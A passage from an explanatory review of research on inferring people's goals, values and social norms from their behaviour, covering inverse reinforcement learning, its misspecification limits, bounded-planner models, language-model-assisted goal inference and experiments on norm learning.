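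When hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the hypothesis. Suppose the shortest program for everything a diner does has 1,000 lines. Any planner and reward that explain her behaviour also reproduce it, so together they can't be much shorter. Explaining her behaviour as habit takes those 1,000 lines and a few more for a reward of zero. Explaining it as enjoyment of whatever she does takes the same 1,000 lines, a few to compare each action with what she does, and a few to pick the action with the highest reward. Both explanations are therefore close to the minimum length. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the lowest total also takes only a few lines, so any explanation and its exact opposite are almost equally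 simple.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the details of human error. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported mainly by the fact that people disagree about what is rational and explain the same conduct differently in different cultures. This suggests that behaviour alone does not determine the right explanation. Favouring simple explanations still fails when computing time is taken into account. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the explanations in the table's three rows but allow mixtures of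 them.

Yet people constantly interpret one another's behaviour, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation. These are assumptions about what people want and what counts as rational, not norms like the tray rule. The Boltzmann rule is one example. It excludes the anti-rational diner by assuming that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. Whether such an assumption is good enough for inferring goals depends on how accurate it has to be.

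### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if an observer assumes a person is perfectly rational, any departure from that assumption can lead to wrong inferences. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. Even if its exponential formula is wrong, the observer will still find out which actions are best, as long as the person tries every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. To learn how the person would rank all policies, including the bad ones, the observer needs the formula to be right but can be mistaken about β, the number that sets how closely choices follow values.

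The observer also has to know how much the person discounts the future and where each action leads. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that both had to be exactly right to guarantee the correct best policies, but they thought a small error would do little damage. They showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one, making the two almost unrelated.

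Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the true one is 0.98. By the observer's reckoning, adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward makes no difference to behaviour. But this addition can be split into two parts:

0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is harmless for someone whose discount factor is 0.98. The remainder is a real reward for arriving at s′. If the potential is 1,000 at the printer and zero everywhere else, the observer may wrongly infer that the woman gets a reward of 10 for going to the printer. With a larger potential, a smaller error in the discount factor could distort the inferred reward just as much. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would not be unusual.

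Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the conclusion. With β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by only 0.02 chooses tea 50.5 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by the same amount chooses tea 49.5 per cent of the time. An observer whose count is off by one percentage point could therefore infer the opposite preference. On Skalse and Abate's scale, which ignores the strength of preferences, this is the largest possible error, although the person would hardly mind getting the wrong drink.

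These are worst cases. A Bayesian observer whose prior favours modest rewards would not infer a potential of 1,000 at a printer. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward would have to remain among them. They also cite more encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them. The theorems show that a nearly correct planner doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, but not how often it leads to one.

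### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Watching the same person in different environments resolves much of the ambiguity about what she likes if the observer knows how she plans. If she can choose between the faulty coffee machine and a cup of tea worth 7, she will usually press the button whether she likes coffee or hot water, because it is worth 9 either way. On a machine that fails half the time, the button is worth 5 to the coffee lover and 45 to the lover of hot water, so only the coffee lover will usually switch to tea. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof from 2022 that an observer who has seen sufficiently different environments can predict behaviour in a new one, even if the reward is not fully determined. But different environments don't help if the observer doesn't know how the person plans, because someone with the opposite likes who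 always chose the option she liked least would behave like the coffee lover at every machine.

The observer can instead build known biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers preferences while allowing for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue whatever is close at hand. A simple version of this discounting divides a reward's value by one plus the delay in minutes. Suppose a woman values a doughnut at 6 and a salad at 10. When the doughnut shop is five minutes away and the salad bar seven, the doughnut's discounted value is 1 and the salad's is 1.25, so she sets off for the salad. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the salad bar still two minutes away, the doughnut's value is 6 and the salad's is only about 3.3, so she goes in.

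An observer who assumes consistent planning would conclude that she had wanted a doughnut all along, but would struggle to explain why she ignored a nearer doughnut shop in the other direction. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both the route and the purchase. The paper also models people who foresee their own weakness and might take a longer route to avoid the shop, which a simpler model would treat as a mistake. This approach corrects only for the biases that the modeller includes, and psychologists have described hundreds. The modeller also has to decide that the doughnut was a lapse, because the same walk would fit a woman who enjoys both looking forward to salads and eating doughnuts.

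**Learned biases.** A system could try to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), by Shah and colleagues, tests this by learning the planner and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, the approach ran into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method of this kind that starts from a nearly rational planner, adjusts it to fit what people do, and also learns from examples in which the reward is already known. For instance, if an experimenter pays people to reach a target and they keep taking a bad route, their planning must be at fault. To apply the result in another setting, such as a cafeteria, the observer has to assume that people make the same mistakes there as in the paid task.

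All three approaches depend on some judgment about when a person's behaviour doesn't reflect what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases also fit the view that the adverts overrode what the buyers wanted. Designers can add a rule that purchases made under manipulation don't count as evidence, but they need some other source for the rule and for the definition of manipulation. Such rules are more convincing where people agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann report that people often agree.

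An observer can also ask people why they acted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which he can beat only with two particular cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet, which fits two explanations. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. Alice then says she was going by the odds. To use invented figures, suppose she would say this 60 per cent of the time if she wanted the money and 20 per cent of the time, as a cover story, if she wanted to flatter him. If the two motives were equally probable before she spoke, the probability that she wanted the money is now 75 per cent.

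But speech is still behaviour, and a planner that always says the opposite of what it believes would fit her words equally well. The observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say and know why they act. The second assumption is doubtful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people reported their own values.

### Inferring values from other values

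Even an observer who interpreted every action correctly would see only a small part of what a person cares about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. In the paper's example, most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom but have never had the chance to show it by running away. A music service can predict which unfamiliar songs someone will like from the tastes of millions of other listeners, but nobody has similar records for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster.

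De Font-Reaulx uses "value" to mean how much a person would care about any outcome, which is broader than a lasting standard such as honesty. He argues that values in this sense have a rational structure, because people want many things as a means to other things. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is sure the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. The cousin probably wants to stay healthy, and a scorpion would threaten his health, so the inference does not require any record of his behaviour around scorpions.

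His formula adds what an outcome o is worth in itself, r(o), to the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

For each x, the impact is the expected value of x if o happens, minus its expected value if o does not. His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having flu is worth −100 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The vaccination's impact is then −4 − (−10) = 6. If a sore arm is worth −1 to her, being vaccinated is worth 5. If she is already immune, the impact is zero and being vaccinated is worth −1.

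Standard inverse reinforcement learning might infer that Miriam values vaccination in itself, and so fail to predict that she would also welcome another way of avoiding flu. It might similarly confuse wanting coffee with disliking every step away from it. A change of circumstances can resolve the ambiguity. If Miriam stopped having vaccinations once she knew she was immune, she probably wanted them only as protection.

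De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. His examples support the weaker claim that an observer who knows a person's basic values and beliefs can work out many of their other values. The list of basic values may still be long, and the observer needs a way to obtain it. The method also assumes that people's values fit their beliefs about cause and effect, which is another normative assumption. An observer could explain Miriam's vaccination by a dread of flu, or by a hospital's requirement that its staff be vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless.

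### Shared tastes and shared norms

The hospital's requirement raises the same problem for norms. In the earlier tray calculation, seeing three strangers return their trays raised the probability of a norm to 0.98, because each diner's tastes were independent of the others'. Suppose instead that the diners may all have grown up with a love of tidiness. Let the prior probability be 0.3 for a norm, 0.1 for a shared taste and 0.6 for neither. A diner returns the tray with probability 0.9 if there is a norm or a shared taste, and 0.26 if there is neither. After three diners return their trays, the probability is 0.72 for a norm, 0.24 for a shared taste and 0.03 for neither. However many more diners the visitor watches, the probability of a norm never rises above 0.75, because a norm and a shared taste predict the same behaviour. An observer who doesn't consider shared tastes will mistake them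 for norms, as agents in simulated societies sometimes do.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* describes how different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose walking to the rack lowers a diner's utility by 2.2. If she gains 4.4 from returning her tray, returning it is worth 2.2 and leaving it is worth 0. If she instead faces a penalty of 4.4 for leaving it, returning it is worth −2.2 and leaving it is worth −4.4. Both options are worth 4.4 less in the second case, so the difference between them is the same, and with β = 1 she returns the tray with a probability of 0.9 either way.

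An earlier choice can distinguish a diner who enjoys returning trays from one who only fears the penalty. If she could have eaten without a tray, an option with a value of 0, the first would take a tray with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Her behaviour in another cafeteria is also informative, because her tastes would be the same but the rule may not apply there.

People's willingness to make an effort to comply is weaker evidence of a norm than it seems. If the rack is further away, fewer people will return their trays, but the number falls by the same amount whether they are motivated by a taste for tidiness or by a norm of equal strength. Effortful compliance favours a norm only if the observer has some other reason to think the person's tastes point the other way. For example, a man who leaves dirty plates all over his own kitchen but carries his tray to the far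 end of the cafeteria probably isn't doing it out of a love of order.

What people do after a breach is usually more informative. In the example, a diner leaves a tray behind with a probability of 0.1 whether there is a norm or only a shared taste, so the breach itself does not help the visitor tell which it is. But someone who just didn't feel like tidying up has nothing to apologise for. Suppose a diner who is seen leaving a tray apologises 20 per cent of the time if there is a norm and 1 per cent if there is only a shared taste. One apology then raises the probability of a norm from 0.75 to 0.98. An excuse also shows the rule's exceptions. "I have to catch my bus" makes sense if diners in a hurry are exempt. Scolding is good evidence of a norm when it comes from someone who gains nothing from a tidy table, but a cleaner might scold a diner to save himself work.

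People scold, apologise or make excuses for a breach only when somebody breaks the rule. If everyone always complies, an observer has no evidence of what would happen after a breach. In a cafeteria where everyone clears their tray, for example, a visitor may have to leave one on the table to see whether anyone objects. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds a related limit when several agents respond to one another. Seeing them follow one fixed pair of policies is not always enough to recover the exact reward, or even to predict how they would respond to different behaviour.

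## Tests of goal inference against human judgments and known goals

The theorems about mistaken planners describe worst cases, so only experiments can show how well goal inference usually works. Some experiments compare a model's inferences with those of people who watched the same behaviour. Others give an agent a goal and test whether the model can infer it from the agent's behaviour.

A model can match human judgments and still be wrong about the actual goal. In one animation by Baker and colleagues, a dot heading for the letter B goes around the end of a wall, although a gap in the wall offers a shorter route. Early on, people thought B was an unlikely goal, because they expected a dot heading for B to use the gap. A model that reproduces their judgment describes human reasoning well, but at that point it is wrong about the destination the experimenters chose.

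### People's judgments of moving dots

The experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2009 measured how closely models' goal inferences matched people's judgments. In the first, 16 participants watched dots move through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The letters A and B were in the two right-hand corners, C was in one of four other places, and a wall extended up from the bottom edge, with or without a gap. Participants were told that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants picked the letter most likely to be the goal and rated the others against it. Baker and colleagues converted these ratings to probabilities and averaged them.

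In a second experiment, 16 people saw the dot's whole path and judged which letter had been its goal at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien travel up to four times and then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with their three inverse planners, which differ in what they assume about goals, and with the rule of thumb that an agent's goal is whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that a model's figures rose and fell exactly in line with people's ratings and 0 means that the two were unrelated.

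| Assumption | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal stays fixed | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There may be a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the last move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planner in the first experiment, since an agent that walks straight to its goal is always moving towards it. Their predictions differ for the animations with a gap in the wall. When a dot had gone round the wall and its latest moves led equally towards A and B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule of thumb ignores the earlier detour, so it gave the two letters about equal probability. If the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

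The models whose final goal cannot change did worse in the second experiment because they produce a single answer for the whole path, while people gave different answers for different points along it.

In the third experiment, people had to decide whether a bend in an alien's path was an accident or a planned stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a man walking home from work plans to stop at a certain shop. He passes the shop on 90 per cent of his walks if he plans to stop there, and on 20 per cent if he does not. Seeing him pass it once raises the probability of a planned stop to 33 per cent, and seeing him pass it on three walks raises it to 91 per cent. If the shop is so far out of his way that he would pass it by accident only 2 per cent of the time, seeing him pass it once raises the probability to 83 per cent. People's predictions followed this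 pattern. They expected the alien to make the detour again when the earlier detours had been long, and when paths from different starting points had all gone through the same square.

These correlations support inverse planning as a description of how people reason about goals, but no single version of it fit best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues also refitted the models' parameters for each experiment. The best value of β, which sets how closely choices follow values, was 2.0 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. The lower value in the second may partly come from the instructions, which told participants that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. The researchers used cross-validation, which scores a model on data not used to fit it, so the more flexible models did not do better merely because they were flexible. But an observer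 outside the laboratory would need to know in advance whether to expect a change of mind or a planned stop, and the models do not explain how people know this.

### Planners with limited foresight

A computer can work out the best move from every square of a 153-square maze, but larger problems have too many states for this. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* saves computation by evaluating only the states that the agent passes through, but it still searches for the best complete plan from each one. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the agent itself cannot plan that far ahead.

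In their model, the agent searches for a route until it has explored a randomly drawn number of states. It then follows the partial plan to the most promising state it has found, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. With the settings they used to generate most of their imperfect agents, it explores about 38 states per search on average, in worlds that mostly have 100,000 or more. The search is also slightly random. The agent explores a state s with a probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal. Here γ is the amount of randomness, not a discount factor.

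Mistakes in this model come from the plan, so they can last for many steps. In one of the test mazes, gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can then no longer reach the gem. Some earlier plan-recognition methods assume that goals are always achievable, so they cannot explain such a path. An observer who allows for short-sighted planning can still conclude that the agent wanted the blue gem.

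Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) infers goals by maintaining a set of weighted guesses called particles. Each particle contains a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the agent moves, SIPS extends any plan that has run out and multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation under its plan. It then rescales the weights so they add up to one. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, SIPS can copy those and drop the others.

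In a hypothetical maze with a red gem, a blue gem, a near key and a far key, four equally weighted particles each represent one combination of gem and key. An observation has a probability, invented for this example, of 0.9 if it fits a particle's plan and 0.05 if it does not. The agent picks up the near key, which nearly eliminates the two far-key particles but leaves the red and blue gems equally likely. The agent then walks past the door to the red gem. Only the particle for the blue gem and the near key fits both moves, so the probability that the agent wants the blue gem rises to 0.94.

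In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS's inferences with the judgments of eight people who watched ten paths, six of which included bad planning or failure. The correlation with people's average judgments was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that used the Boltzmann rule. On one path, the agent fetches a key, then turns back for another that it needs for the blue gem. After it turned back, people's judgments and SIPS's inferences both switched to the blue gem. The Boltzmann program kept giving the yellow gem a higher probability, because under its rule an agent quite often undoes its last step. This example shows why the two programs' results differ, but eight people are too few to measure the size of the difference precisely.

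They also tested the programs on known goals. The four tasks were taking a taxi passenger to a destination, collecting a gem, stacking lettered blocks into a word, and attacking a set of computer servers. The table shows how often each program ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

| Task and number of possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | The same, given the whole path in advance |
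|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block words (5) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Servers (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The program in the middle column sampled possible states at random and stopped after at most 250,000 rounds of calculation. In the gem and server tasks it did no better than chance, which is 33 per cent with three goals and 5 per cent with twenty. It had run out of computing time, so this result is not evidence against the Boltzmann rule itself. The program in the last column had an advantage that no real observer has, because it could concentrate on states the agent was known to visit. At this late stage it was more accurate than SIPS in all four tasks. Its lead in the gem task was slight, although it matched people's judgments far less well than SIPS did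 on the pilot study's gem paths. After the first quarter of a path, however, SIPS ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for this program.

The probability a program gives its answer also matters, especially to a helper that acts only when it is fairly sure. In the server task, the program with advance knowledge always ranked the true goal first by the three-quarter mark, but gave it an average probability of only 0.53. SIPS ranked the true goal first in 87 per cent of cases and gave it an average probability of 0.87. These two figures would match if SIPS put nearly all its weight on one goal every time, even when it was wrong. A helper that relied on the first program would often wait too long, while one that relied on SIPS might sometimes start the wrong job with full confidence.

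SIPS also had an advantage, because the imperfect paths in these tests came from the same planning model that it assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore tried it on other agents, including five people who each produced 30 paths. It ranked the people's true goal first in 79 per cent of cases with gems and 73 per cent with block words. For simulated agents that fitted its assumptions, the figures were 73 per cent with gems and 87 per cent with block words. But when simulated agents in the block-words task used a cruder estimate of how far they were from finishing, its accuracy fell to 43 per cent, partly because their behaviour was so erratic that any observer would struggle to infer their goals. These results are consistent with the theorems on wrong planning models, which allow for both small and large losses of accuracy.

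*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* distinguishes three kinds of mistake: bad plans, confused goals and accidental actions. Someone laying a table for soup, for example, may confuse the goal with one similar in meaning and set out dessert spoons, or may drop a spoon by accident. The distinction matters to a teacher, who would explain the difference between the spoons to one pupil but pick up the spoon another had dropped. It also matters to anyone deciding whether to blame or forgive.

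### Goals that nobody has listed

Each of these programs chose from at most 20 named goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) returned to the block-word task without a short list of goals. They told 100 participants in the United States that an agent was spelling an English word of three to eight letters. Between 145 and 807 words were possible, depending on the blocks. Each participant watched eight of the 16 scenarios, typed in guesses at set points and could delete earlier ones. A correct word earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses, which gave participants a reason to delete words that no longer seemed likely.

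An observer could run the full calculation for every word, but the computation would grow in proportion to the number of words. The paper's model, an open-ended version of SIPS, considers only words that the blocks suggest. If someone puts an *i* on top of *n* and *k*, a simple statistical model of English spelling can complete the fragment as "pink". Inverse planning then checks that word against the agent's moves. If the next move puts a *t* on top of the *p*, "pink" becomes improbable, because the agent would have to remove the *t* to use that *p*. Spelling statistics alone would not rule against "pink", since it is still a natural way to finish the fragment.

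The model weights each proposed word by the joint probability of the word and the observed moves, divided by the probability of proposing that word. The division keeps a word from gaining weight just because it is likely to be proposed. With two new proposals per step, the model examines at most 20 words over ten steps, while the full calculation might examine 807.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much each method's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. The combined model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and matched people most closely when it held only two particles at a time. The full calculation scored 0.31, and spelling suggestions alone scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Under the usual definition of this measure, a model with a score of 0.36 shares about 53 per cent of its probability with the participants, and one with a score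 of 0.31 shares about 47 per cent.

In some misleading scenarios, the first few moves suggested one word but were preparation for another. People and the combined model both got stuck on early guesses such as "atom" and "custom", a mistake that the full calculation should avoid, so the model resembles people more closely here because it shares their errors. In other scenarios, a move would have been irrational for an obvious word, as with "pink". There, people and the combined model were both considerably more accurate than spelling suggestions alone, which is better evidence that people reason about plans.

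The differences in overlap are small, and two choices in the analysis may have affected them. The researchers tuned the model's settings to increase its similarity to the participants, although the full calculation used the same settings. They also left out 175 of the 800 responses, 36 because the participant never updated their guesses and 139 because the participant added guesses without deleting any. The researchers attributed these responses to people not following the instructions. Some participants may instead have found it easier to add an idea than to give one up, and a model that constantly filters out old guesses would fit them worse.

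### Programs that describe an intention

A dictionary lists the possible goals in a word game, but most human goals have no such list. A language model can propose goals without one. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses this ability to teach a robot a household task from one to three demonstrations. The model, trained on both images and text, examines the demonstrations and writes several short Python programs, each describing a possible intention, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright and in order of size. Because each program identifies objects by what they are rather than where they stood, the robot can run it in a different kitchen.

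A planning program then scores each candidate by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that was the intention. The language model receives the scores and notes on which parts failed, then writes a better set. Its proposals serve as a rough prior, and the planner supplies the likelihood.

The score applies the Boltzmann rule at two levels. The demonstrator chooses a strategy, such as putting a mug straight down on a coaster or pulling the coaster closer first, and then chooses the exact movements within that strategy. A strategy counts as better if there are many low-effort ways to carry it out, on the assumption that people prefer plans that don't depend on luck. The planner must also evaluate strategies the demonstrator did not use, because a detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct route was available.

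The score also favours intentions that narrow down what the demonstrator would do. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that someone who only wanted the mug on the coaster would keep it upright all the way in one out of 20 easy movements. One demonstration in which the mug stays upright then favours, by 20 to 1, the intention to put it there and keep it upright. Three such demonstrations favour it by 8,000 to 1. Like a norm, the requirement to keep the mug upright forbids some ways of reaching a goal, though it applies to a single task and is not shared by a group of people.

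Zandonati and colleagues tested the system on 35 tasks in a simulated tabletop world, where they knew the intention behind each demonstration. For comparison, they let the language model write and revise its programs without the planner's scores. They then ran the resulting programs in new scenes and counted how often the outcome satisfied the true intention.

| Type of task and number of demonstrations | With the planner's scores | Language model without them |
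|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial, three | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions or counting, three | 24% | 14% |

Two further demonstrations almost doubled the complete system's success on spatial tasks but barely helped the language model alone, seemingly because it had no test of whether a guess explained the behaviour. The gap in the last row is less certain, since each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. Participants who watched the demonstrations and described the intention in their own words were also often wrong, and the system did better after three demonstrations than participants did after one.

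Zandonati and colleagues also used a real robot arm, on four tasks that each took several minutes to demonstrate. The system identified the intention in three of the four. It succeeded in new scenes 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the language model never identified the intention and succeeded 10 per cent of the time after three demonstrations, so these successes were accidental. Also withholding the reconstruction of the scene improved the results somewhat, apparently because the language model had been fitting its programs too closely to one scene. Four tasks are a small sample, and the success rates measure how the programs behaved in reconstructed scenes. On the physical arm, missed grasps and dropped objects caused further failures unrelated to inferring the goal.

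### Programs that describe a routine

A program can also predict behaviour without mentioning a goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, give the example of someone who steps into a crosswalk. Other people can predict what the pedestrian will do from a familiar routine, without asking where the pedestrian is going or what they believe. The paper's system, ROTE, asks a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed moves, then weights them using Bayes' rule, with a higher prior for shorter programs.

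Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. The grid world in the main tests has six actions, so if ε is 0.1, the predicted action gets 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.02. A program that correctly predicts five moves in a row then has a likelihood of 0.59. One wrong prediction among the five reduces that to 0.013, which makes the program 45 times less probable relative to its rivals.

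Jha and colleagues compared ROTE's predictions with those of 25 people, who saw the first 20 steps of a path and predicted the next five. Some paths came from ten handwritten routines, such as patrolling the grid, and others from ten people acting out those routines. On average, ROTE predicted about as well as the participants. For the handwritten routines, the difference was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest one. Performance also varied by routine in a way that matters for inferring goals. ROTE predicted better than people when someone was moving in an L-shape, but worse when someone was moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

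The study also compared language models used alone with language models used as parts of a Bayesian model. One method asked a language model for the agent's next action. Another, AutoToM, used a language model to propose beliefs, goals and desires, and inverse planning to turn them into a predicted action. ROTE was more accurate than both, in the grid world and in a simulated household where agents controlled by language models did chores. Its programs still predicted an agent's moves in a new layout, though somewhat less accurately.

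The comparison favours ROTE in one respect, because many of the agents really were following routines. It also used only small language models, with between 8 and 16 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what the far more capable models of 2026 could infer without help. The same caution applies to the robot study. In both studies, a language model did better when a separate calculation tested its guesses against the behaviour, but a stronger model might make better guesses to begin with, or check them more carefully itself.

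ROTE's task was to predict actions, so even a perfect score on this test would not establish the goal behind them. A program that predicts a diner will walk to the rack after every meal could be right every day, but it would still predict the walk if the cafeteria abolished its tray rule. Jha and colleagues found that strict routines fit the simulated household poorly, and suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

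### Tests without an answer key

All the tests of accuracy depend on someone choosing the goal in advance, whether it is a gem, a word or an arrangement of blocks. Designers also decide what a goal can be. The robot's programs can filter and count objects in any way Python allows, but the final instructions must use relations the cameras can check, such as "in", "on" and "upright". An intention to leave the kitchen as its owner likes it would have to be expressed using those relations.

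Values are harder to test in this way because an experimenter can assign someone a goal, such as fetching the blue gem, but cannot assign a lifelong concern for honesty. Paying participants to be honest for an afternoon would give them the goal of earning the money. Researchers can compare an inferred value with what the person says about themselves or with what other people conclude, but self-reports can be mistaken, and the misleading block towers show that observers can share an error.

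These tests also do not show whether a program can infer norms. The dots, the gem hunters and the word builders all acted alone, so a program could infer all of their goals without deciding whether an agent was following a rule shared with others.

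## Experiments on how people learn values, norms and moral rules

To study how people learn shared rules, researchers need stories or animations with at least two characters, and these usually have no known correct answers. If a participant says that a fictional restaurant probably has a rule about trays, researchers can't check whether that is true, so they can only compare a model's judgments with participants' judgments. A close match shows how people judge, but not whether their judgments are correct or the rule is good.

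### Inferring a norm from a breach

Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They gave the participants two illustrated stories, one about an obligation and the other about a prohibition. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant that has a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, who has been watching without Bailey's knowledge, can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the second, Avery drops some crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

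For each story, a participant answered one of five sets of questions. In four of the sets, participants estimated the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule, such as how likely the norm was at the outset, what the characters probably wanted, and how likely they were to act in a certain way given the norm and their desires. After seeing what Bailey did and whether Casey objected, about 50 people answered the fifth set, judging how likely the norm was and what the characters wanted. Tan and Ong applied Bayes' rule to the answers from the first four sets and compared the results with the judgments in the fifth. Because different people answered the fifth set for each story, the match could not come from participants trying to be consistent with their own earlier answers.

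The comparison included their three models of how a norm affects action and two reduced models, one without norms and one without desires. The table gives each model's correlation with people's conclusions.

| Model | Tray story | Littering story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms change desires and also act directly | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Norms act directly and leave desires alone | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
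| Norms act only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.858 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 | 0.423 |

Tan and Ong prefer the model in the top row, but for the tray story it ranked last among the three complete models and did no better than the model without norms. They acknowledge that this result is hard to interpret, and suggest that participants may have had different ideas of how norms work, which averaging would hide.

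Part of the evidence for the top row, in which norms affect actions both directly and through desires, comes from participants' judgments about desires and actions. Participants thought Bailey and Casey were both more likely to want the tray returned if there was a norm, which counts against the model in which norms don't affect desires. They also thought a norm made returning the tray more likely whatever Bailey wanted, which counts against the model in which norms affect actions only through desires. Both results also held for littering.

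The remaining evidence comes from the conclusions people drew about littering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer is 80 per cent sure there is a norm against littering, and thinks that 50 per cent of people would want to drop the paper without the norm and 30 per cent with it. Of those who want to drop it, 80 per cent do, as do 5 per cent of the others. If the norm works only through desires, seeing Avery drop the paper lowers the probability of the norm to 72 per cent, because the observer attributes the act mostly to Avery's desire to drop it. If the norm also restrains people directly, so that only 30 per cent of those who want to drop the paper do so, and 2 per cent of the others, the probability falls to 49 per cent. The model in which the norm worked only through desires overestimated how strongly people would still believe in the norm after seeing it broken, and the top-row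 model's predictions were closer.

The fifth set of questions asked for only about eight different conclusions per story, and with so few points a gap of a few hundredths between two correlations could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports the general claim that people combine what several individuals do into a judgment about a shared norm, but it is much weaker evidence about which of the three models describes their reasoning.

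Many participants were also certain of the norm before anyone in the story had done anything. Someone who is already 95 per cent sure of a tray rule cannot become much surer when Bailey returns the tray, so the experiment could detect a loss of belief more easily than a gain. Tan and Ong recommend testing people in a less familiar setting, where they have no idea what the norms might be.

### Learning how far a rule extends

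Tan and Ong cite research by Schmidt and colleagues (2016) in which three-year-olds inferred a norm from a single action. But a child who knows that there is a rule must still work out what it covers. Suppose a girl at nursery sees another child told off for pouring water on the floor. The rule might be "don't pour water on the floor" or "don't let there be water on the floor", which would also forbid walking past a puddle without wiping it up. Many moral rules are like the first, in that they forbid people to cause a harm but do not require them to prevent it.

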